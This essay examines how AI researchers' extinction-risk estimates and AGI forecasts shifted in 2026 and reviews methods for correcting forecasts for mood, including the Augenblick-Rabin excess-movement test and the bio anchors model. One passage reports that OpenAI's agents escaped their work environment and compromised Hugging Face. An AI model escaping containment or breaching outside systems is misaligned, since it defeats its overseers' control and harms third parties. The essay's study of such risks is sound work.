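On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post, which had 24.1 million views. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, then put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

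Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. Her own article shows how easily these estimates change as people repeat them. She quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and then restates it as "by 2030", which would put the same risk into less than half the time.

The figures themselves were not unusual. In the 2023 ESPAI, between 41% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, had already put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. Nanda's estimate was in line with those answers. Hubinger's was more extreme because it covered only ten years. Neither figure shows that the person who gave it had become more worried.

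Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, is a better example of someone whose opinion may have changed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of permanently losing control of AI in the very near term. But Christiano had already put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023, so the change in 2026 seems to have been mostly about how soon it might happen.

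There were also good reasons to worry more. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were supposed to work in and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its work on its most advanced models. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds that AI had become much better over the previous year at working independently, hacking and speeding up AI research.

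Modest evidence could justify a large change in a low estimate. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% gives it odds of 5 to 95. If an escape like this is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, the odds become 10 to 95, and the estimate rises to about 9.5%. Someone who had always expected such escapes should change their estimate much less.

One survey of national security specialists closed just before these events. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the work, said in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that the recent loss-of-control incidents had all happened after it closed, and that she was sure they would have influenced the results. She is probably right, but nobody measured the change. The latest ESPAI, from December 2024, also predates the incidents.

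People had become more willing to voice concern about AI, and some said so. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press but expressed fear to him in private. The Center for AI Safety published its statement partly because people found it hard to voice such concerns. Once a few respected people speak, others risk less by joining in, so public warnings can multiply while private estimates stay the same.

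Experts can also start paying more attention to a risk before they change their estimate of it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had always worried more about climate change than about AI. He agreed to advise a new AI safety institute after its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on the problem. Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. Tsimerman's alarm had persuaded him to study the risk, which was a sensible response and didn't require him to share that alarm.

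Media attention therefore seems to have changed most in 2026, followed by researchers' willingness to speak. Researchers' estimates probably changed least, although the incidents gave them reason to raise their numbers and no repeated survey has yet covered the period. Many experts had given similar numbers anonymously three years before, but a newspaper reader could easily have concluded that they had suddenly become frightened.

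### Wanting a slowdown

Researchers' opinions about policy may have changed more than their risk estimates. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% of respondents said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress and 27% chose the current speed. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% supported it. By November 2026, more than half of researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

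Support for a slowdown probably grew, but these figures can't show by how much. A researcher could want slower development of the most advanced models but faster progress in AI for medicine. That person might have answered "faster" in 2023 and "slow" in 2026 without changing their mind.

In July 2026, 1,171 AI company employees made a more cautious request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, and the statement gives no probability of disaster. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if slowing down ever becomes necessary.

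The signatories had various reasons for signing. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Stephanie Chan wrote that progress kept surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions". If progress was always faster than she predicted, her updates were too small, which is the opposite of overreacting to excitement.

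Support for slowing AI development depends on how large people think the risk is and whether they think a slowdown would reduce it. Suppose one researcher puts the risk of extinction at 4% and thinks a coordinated slowdown would halve it. Another puts it at 20% but thinks a slowdown would only let less careful developers take the lead. The first has a reason to support a slowdown and the second has a reason to oppose it, even though the second's risk estimate is five times as high. The Trump administration makes a similar argument to the second researcher's, saying American companies can't pause because Chinese companies won't.

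A low estimate can also be enough to justify action. Gowers calculates that reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. In a Delphi study described by MIT Sloan, 272 experts estimated catastrophic risks from AI at far above the levels safety standards normally tolerate. Researchers who have put the risk at 5% since 2016 could therefore have started to support a slowdown simply because governments and companies had begun to treat it as a real option.

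## How forecasters can correct for mood

Forecasters usually can't tell how much of a revision came from evidence and how much came from the excitement or gloom around them. But if they have a long record of their probabilities, they can use a test devised by Augenblick and Rabin to check whether they revise their forecasts more than what they learned justifies. The test works even if nobody knows what the right forecast would have been.

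### A test for excessive revision

The test compares movement, which is the sum of a forecaster's squared revisions, with the fall in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a probability p is p(1 − p). For a rational forecaster, movement and the fall in uncertainty should be equal on average.

Two tosses of a fair coin show how this works. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero and stays there, a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a movement of 0.0625 + 0.25, or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the starting uncertainty.

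Now suppose someone forecasts whether AGI will arrive by 2035, and publishes 20%, then 40%, 20% and 35%:

movement = 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.1025

rise in uncertainty = 0.35 × 0.65 − 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.0675

excess movement = 0.1025 + 0.0675 = 0.17

The forecaster has made three large revisions and ended up less certain than before, but one record like this proves very little. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% will have a total movement of 0.16 on average by the time the question has an answer. The total can reach 3.2 no more than one time in 20, because otherwise the average would be higher than 0.16. Reaching 3.2 would take 80 swings of 20 percentage points. Augenblick and Rabin also derive stricter limits, but this forecaster's total of 0.1025 is far below those too.

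The test therefore needs many records. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take about 30 records like the one above. The records should also concern different events. If 300 experts all forecast whether AGI will arrive by 2035, their forecasts provide far fewer than 300 independent tests because the experts have seen much the same news.

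Augenblick and Rabin studied 3,408 geopolitical forecasters and 291 events, and found that the forecasts moved about 20% too much. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, those with more excess movement in the first half of a year also tended to have more in the second half (a correlation of 0.71). An organisation that runs a panel could therefore find out which members tend to overreact, and tell them.

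The test has some blind spots that matter for AI. When a forecast moves from p to q, the excess movement is

(1 − 2p)(q − p)

This is always zero if p is 50%, so the test can't detect an overreaction that starts there. If p is below 50%, any rise counts as excess, even when the evidence justifies it. Forecasters who thought AGI by 2035 was unlikely, then raised their estimates because AI improved quickly, would appear to have overreacted. Correcting for this requires a set of questions that includes some where progress fell short of expectations as well as some where it exceeded them.

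The test also fails if forecasters publish only a year. Augenblick and Rabin proved that any sequence of average values could come from a rational person who thinks extreme outcomes are possible. Someone who gives a small probability to AGI taking thousands of years could reasonably move their average date by decades. AI forecasters who want others to check their forecasts should therefore publish the probability of AGI by a few fixed dates. Even then, excess movement wouldn't show that mood was the cause, since forecasters can also overreact to new models.

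### Deciding in advance what would count

Forecasters can make it harder for mood to influence them by writing down which results would change their forecast, and by how much. Suppose that in January a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2032. They choose two benchmark results that might appear during the year and estimate how likely each is in either case:

| Result during the year | Chance if AGI arrives by 2032 | Chance if it doesn't | Multiply the odds by, if the result appears | Multiply the odds by, if it doesn't |
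|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model completes half of a set of month-long software projects | 60% | 30% | 2 | 4/7 |
| A robot completes half of a set of chores in unfamiliar kitchens | 30% | 10% | 3 | 7/9 |

They also write that they will reconsider only if AI companies plan to build less computing power, and that a fall in share prices alone won't be enough.

In April, AI shares lose a third of their value. No company cancels a data centre, so the forecast stays at 30%. In June a model passes the software benchmark, and the forecaster doubles the odds:

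(30 / 70) × 2 = 6 / 7

Odds of 6 to 7 are a probability of 46%. By the end of December no robot has passed the kitchen benchmark, so the forecaster multiplies those odds by 7/9. The new odds are 2 to 3, and the forecast falls to 40%.

Without the written numbers, the crash could have changed the forecast indirectly. A gloomy forecaster in June might have decided that the software result was only 1.2 times as likely if AGI was near as if it was not, which would have given a forecast of 34%. They would have had a technical reason for barely changing their forecast, and nobody could have seen that mood had lowered it by 12 percentage points.

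Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak signals, and written estimates may also curb this. A forecaster who has to estimate in advance how much a minor model release should change their forecast may realise that it should hardly matter.

The method has drawbacks. The most important news of the year may not be on the list, and the forecaster will then have to judge it under the influence of the current mood. The estimates are also guesses, and a forecaster who makes them in an excited January may overrate every result. The forecaster can multiply the odds for two results only if they are independent evidence. Scores on two coding benchmarks usually rise together, so counting both in full would count the same progress twice.

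### Shared errors and private ones

Averaging many forecasts is the usual way to make them more reliable, but it does little to correct for mood. Suppose 100 forecasters each make a random error of about ten percentage points, and a boom adds another five points to everybody's forecast. Averaging shrinks the random errors to about one point (10/√100 = 1) but leaves the five points from the boom.

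Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, developed a way to measure these two kinds of error. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Noise is variation unrelated to what will happen. If someone says 60% when the evidence supports 40%, one forecast isn't enough to tell whether they always overestimate change or were careless that day, so the method needs forecasts of many events.

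One study examined a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. A month before each outcome, noise caused about half of the forecasters' error, while bias and a lack of information each caused about a quarter. The organisers had trained some participants to avoid biases, and this training improved their forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise.

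AI forecasters could copy the training but would struggle to copy the measurement. The groups that Satopää and colleagues compared had each forecast between 87 and 191 questions, and the method assumes that errors on different questions are mostly unrelated. That assumption may not hold during an AI boom, because one mood could affect every question about AI. Researchers who studied only the present boom could measure a bias, but they would also need scored forecasts from a slump to tell whether it came from the boom or was permanent.

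Forecasters can at least limit how far a shared error spreads by recording their own view before they read anyone else's. When one famous person changes their mind and others defer to them, it looks as if many people reached the new view independently. Private first answers would show how many did.

Discussing forecasts also helps. In the tournament, people who worked in teams and could see one another's predictions had less bias, less noise and more information than people who worked alone. The organisers had told them to question one another so that they wouldn't just conform. A sensible procedure would be to record a private forecast, discuss it, revise it and publish both versions. The main difficulty is that most AI forecasters already know what the famous ones think before they write their own forecasts.

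### Small, frequent revisions

People who forecast well tend to revise often and by small amounts. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people from the same tournament who had worked alone. The average participant made two forecasts per question and revised by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters, analysed separately, made about five forecasts per question and revised by 11 points.

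Atanasov and colleagues divided the 515 people by how often and how far they moved, and scored them on other questions. On the scale they used, a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5:

| Usual revisions | Average error score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

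Atanasov and colleagues warn against concluding that forecasters should make smaller revisions. People who made small revisions did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed less correction. When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions up to 30% smaller, the final forecasts got worse by as much as 4%. About 65% of participants would have done better with larger revisions.

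This is compatible with Augenblick and Rabin's finding that geopolitical forecasters move too much. Someone who starts at 80%, drops to 50%, returns to 70% and finishes at 30%, when the right answer is 5%, has revised their forecast a lot but still hasn't lowered it enough.

Revising often is probably more useful than revising in small steps. People who revised often became more accurate as a question went on, apparently because they took in more news. Someone forecasting AI who reviews the evidence on the first day of every month would also be less likely to revise only when everyone is excited. Small revisions may suit AI forecasts less well. Atanasov and colleagues caution that their results may not apply where single events often change the outlook, as in drug trials, and the release of a major new model can be such an event. Someone who limited every revision to two points would have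 needed years to account for what coding agents could do by early 2026.

### The same question, on a schedule

A survey's wording and choice of respondents can change the forecast date by more than a decade, so organisers who want to measure changes of mind should keep both fixed. Timing also matters, because organisers who run a survey whenever AI is in the news will mostly collect opinions from excited or frightened periods.

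A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety discusses this problem in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. He contrasts surveying researchers "every few years" with a system that guarantees regular surveys. In that system, people in forecasting tournaments would predict the survey results five years ahead, and the organisers could score their predictions.

Fixed questions become outdated, though. Models reach the top score on a benchmark, and a definition of AGI that seemed demanding in 2020 may seem trivial now. One colleague of the Samotsvety forecaster knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI that people had used in forecasting questions. Using only one makes forecasts comparable but makes them depend on that definition's quirks. Organisers can instead ask several overlapping questions every time and combine the answers into an index, but this takes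 more work, and forecasters find it dull to answer five versions of nearly the same question. When organisers have to replace a question, they can ask the old and new versions together for at least one round to see how much of the change in forecasts comes from the wording.

### Starting from a trend

Forecasters can also begin with a number that doesn't depend on this month's news, such as a long trend in computing power or how often similar events have happened, and then adjust it for the details of the case. The tournament's hour of training included this advice, and Atanasov and colleagues suggest it may have made people react less to each new story. Trained participants' revisions were 12% smaller, and their forecasts were roughly 8% to 10% more accurate.

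But past frequencies can mislead people after a quiet period. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 2% every year while another says 0%. There is an 82% chance that nothing will happen in ten years, in which case the forecaster who said 0% will have the better record. The Samotsvety forecaster worries that people who trained on short-term questions have learned to predict "no change" for this reason, and will be slow to recognise a technology that causes large changes.

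The best-known attempt to forecast AGI from a trend is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "bio anchors" report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AGI, using five comparisons with biology, including the human brain and all the computation in the brains of every animal that ever lived. She then projected the growth of "effective" computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. An algorithm that needs half the computation is as good as twice the hardware. Her median date for AGI was in the 2050s.

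Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that most of the method has held up well. The strange biological comparisons hardly affected the result, because the highest and lowest cancelled out. Cotra was also nearly right about how much companies would spend. But she expected better algorithms to increase effective computing power by about 30% a year, and they increased it by about 200%. As a result, effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. When another forecaster, John Crox, put newer figures into a later version of the model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

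Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a given result halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She lowered the figure because she thought progress towards AGI would be slower than progress on a narrow task. Progress towards AGI was actually faster, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements in image recognition.

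A rough calculation shows how much each mistake mattered. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective computing power of 2020:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| The same, without lowering the figure for algorithms | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| The same, with the true figure for algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| True figures for everything | 10.7-fold | 12 |

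Cotra's deliberate caution added about four years to her forecast, and relying on the wrong kind of task added another five. A trend therefore protects a forecast from mood only if the forecaster chooses the right trend and limits adjustments to it.

### Adding years to allow for hype

Many people think forecasters should add years to any AI forecast, because the dates in earlier ones were too early. The founders of the field expected human-level machines decades too early, and company leaders still tend to predict their own products too early. If someone's predictions have usually taken twice as long as they said, it makes sense to double the time in their next one.

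Correcting for mood by forecasting longer waits has generally worked badly. It would have worsened the score that Levermore gave the 2016 survey of AI researchers, and most of the forecasts scored since then were already too cautious. People who recommend this correction are mostly thinking of the famous failed forecasts of the 1960s, which came from a handful of optimists.

Adding years to a forecast can also be a way of following the mood. A reader of Alexander's review suggested that social pressure had more or less settled the bio anchors result in advance. In 2020, a date in the 2050s sounded bold but respectable. The reader argued that if Cotra had used the right figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader thought she would have done this unconsciously, and pointed out that she later moved her date to 2040,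 when opinion was also shifting toward earlier dates. Cotra said she moved it mostly because of further thought and conversation, not new events.

Alexander had considered this explanation and come to doubt it. He said Cotra had little freedom to choose another figure because the image recognition study was the only one of its kind available. Even if she had raised the figure instead of lowering it, her date would have been much too late. The reader replied that Cotra's later revision had changed about five other parts of the model, so she had plenty of freedom elsewhere. He also admitted that the social explanation is very hard to disprove.

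Neither of them can show what Cotra would have done with better data. But she openly lowered an uncertain figure after writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She gave reasons for lowering it, though other people could have argued for a higher one. When a figure is that uncertain, a forecaster who is anxious not to sound like a salesman will find the cautious reasons more convincing.

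A forecaster who distrusts a model does better to spread the probability more widely in both directions than to move the date later. The bio anchors report gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median Alexander considered current in early 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model for treating uncertain inputs as single fixed numbers. If Cotra had given algorithmic progress a range from 30% to 200% a year, her median would have moved somewhat earlier, and the model would have given early dates much more weight. Testing how much each input affected the answer would also have shown her which input to research further.

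### Which remedies have evidence from AI

Most of the evidence comes from forecasts of world events:

| Remedy | Evidence from AI forecasts | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for excess movement | No large test | Geopolitical forecasts |
| Fixing the weight of evidence in advance | None | Indirect, from experiments and markets |
| Forecasting privately, then discussing | Debate barely changed estimates of extinction risk | Delphi studies and forecasting teams |
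| Small, frequent revisions | None | Geopolitical forecasts |
| Fixed questions and panels | Experiments with wording in researcher surveys | Not needed |
| Separating bias from noise | None | Geopolitical forecasts |
| Starting from a trend | The bio anchors report, in one detailed case | Training that included base rates |
| Adding years | Made the 2016 survey's forecasts less accurate | Not needed |

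The typical question in the geopolitical tournament lasted about three months, so participants soon learned from their mistakes, whereas AGI forecasters may wait decades to find out whether they were right. Philip Tetlock, who helped to run the tournament, had found in earlier research that experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. A later study found reasonably good forecasts 25 years ahead, but it covered slowly changing political trends, and few people think AI is changing slowly.

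AI researchers could easily fill several of these gaps. The organisers of a panel such as LEAP could randomly ask half of its members to set their likelihood ratios before the next round. If those members revised their forecasts less than the other half after a market crash, and predicted the next year's benchmark scores at least as well, this would be the first real evidence for the method.

### Comparing two published forecasts

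Readers can avoid the worst mistakes without statistics by checking whether the forecasts they compare come from the same people answering the same question. In 2023 the researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave 2047 as their median date for HLMI, and in 2026 the experts on LEAP gave 2050 for AGI. These dates can't show whether experts became more pessimistic during those three years of rapid progress, because different people answered different questions. HLMI includes physical work, and LEAP's AGI mostly doesn't. LEAP's date also assumes that AGI arrives this century, and without that assumption it would be around 2057.

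When the same people answer the same question twice, it helps to ask both times for the probability of AGI by one fixed year, because a median date can jump after a modest change of opinion. A reader can then look at the reasons for the change. A reason is more convincing if the forecaster named it before the result came in, as Wiblin did when he wrote in July 2026 that faster progress at Anthropic would be a big deal. It is less convincing if the same facts were available when the earlier forecast was made and only the headlines have changed since.
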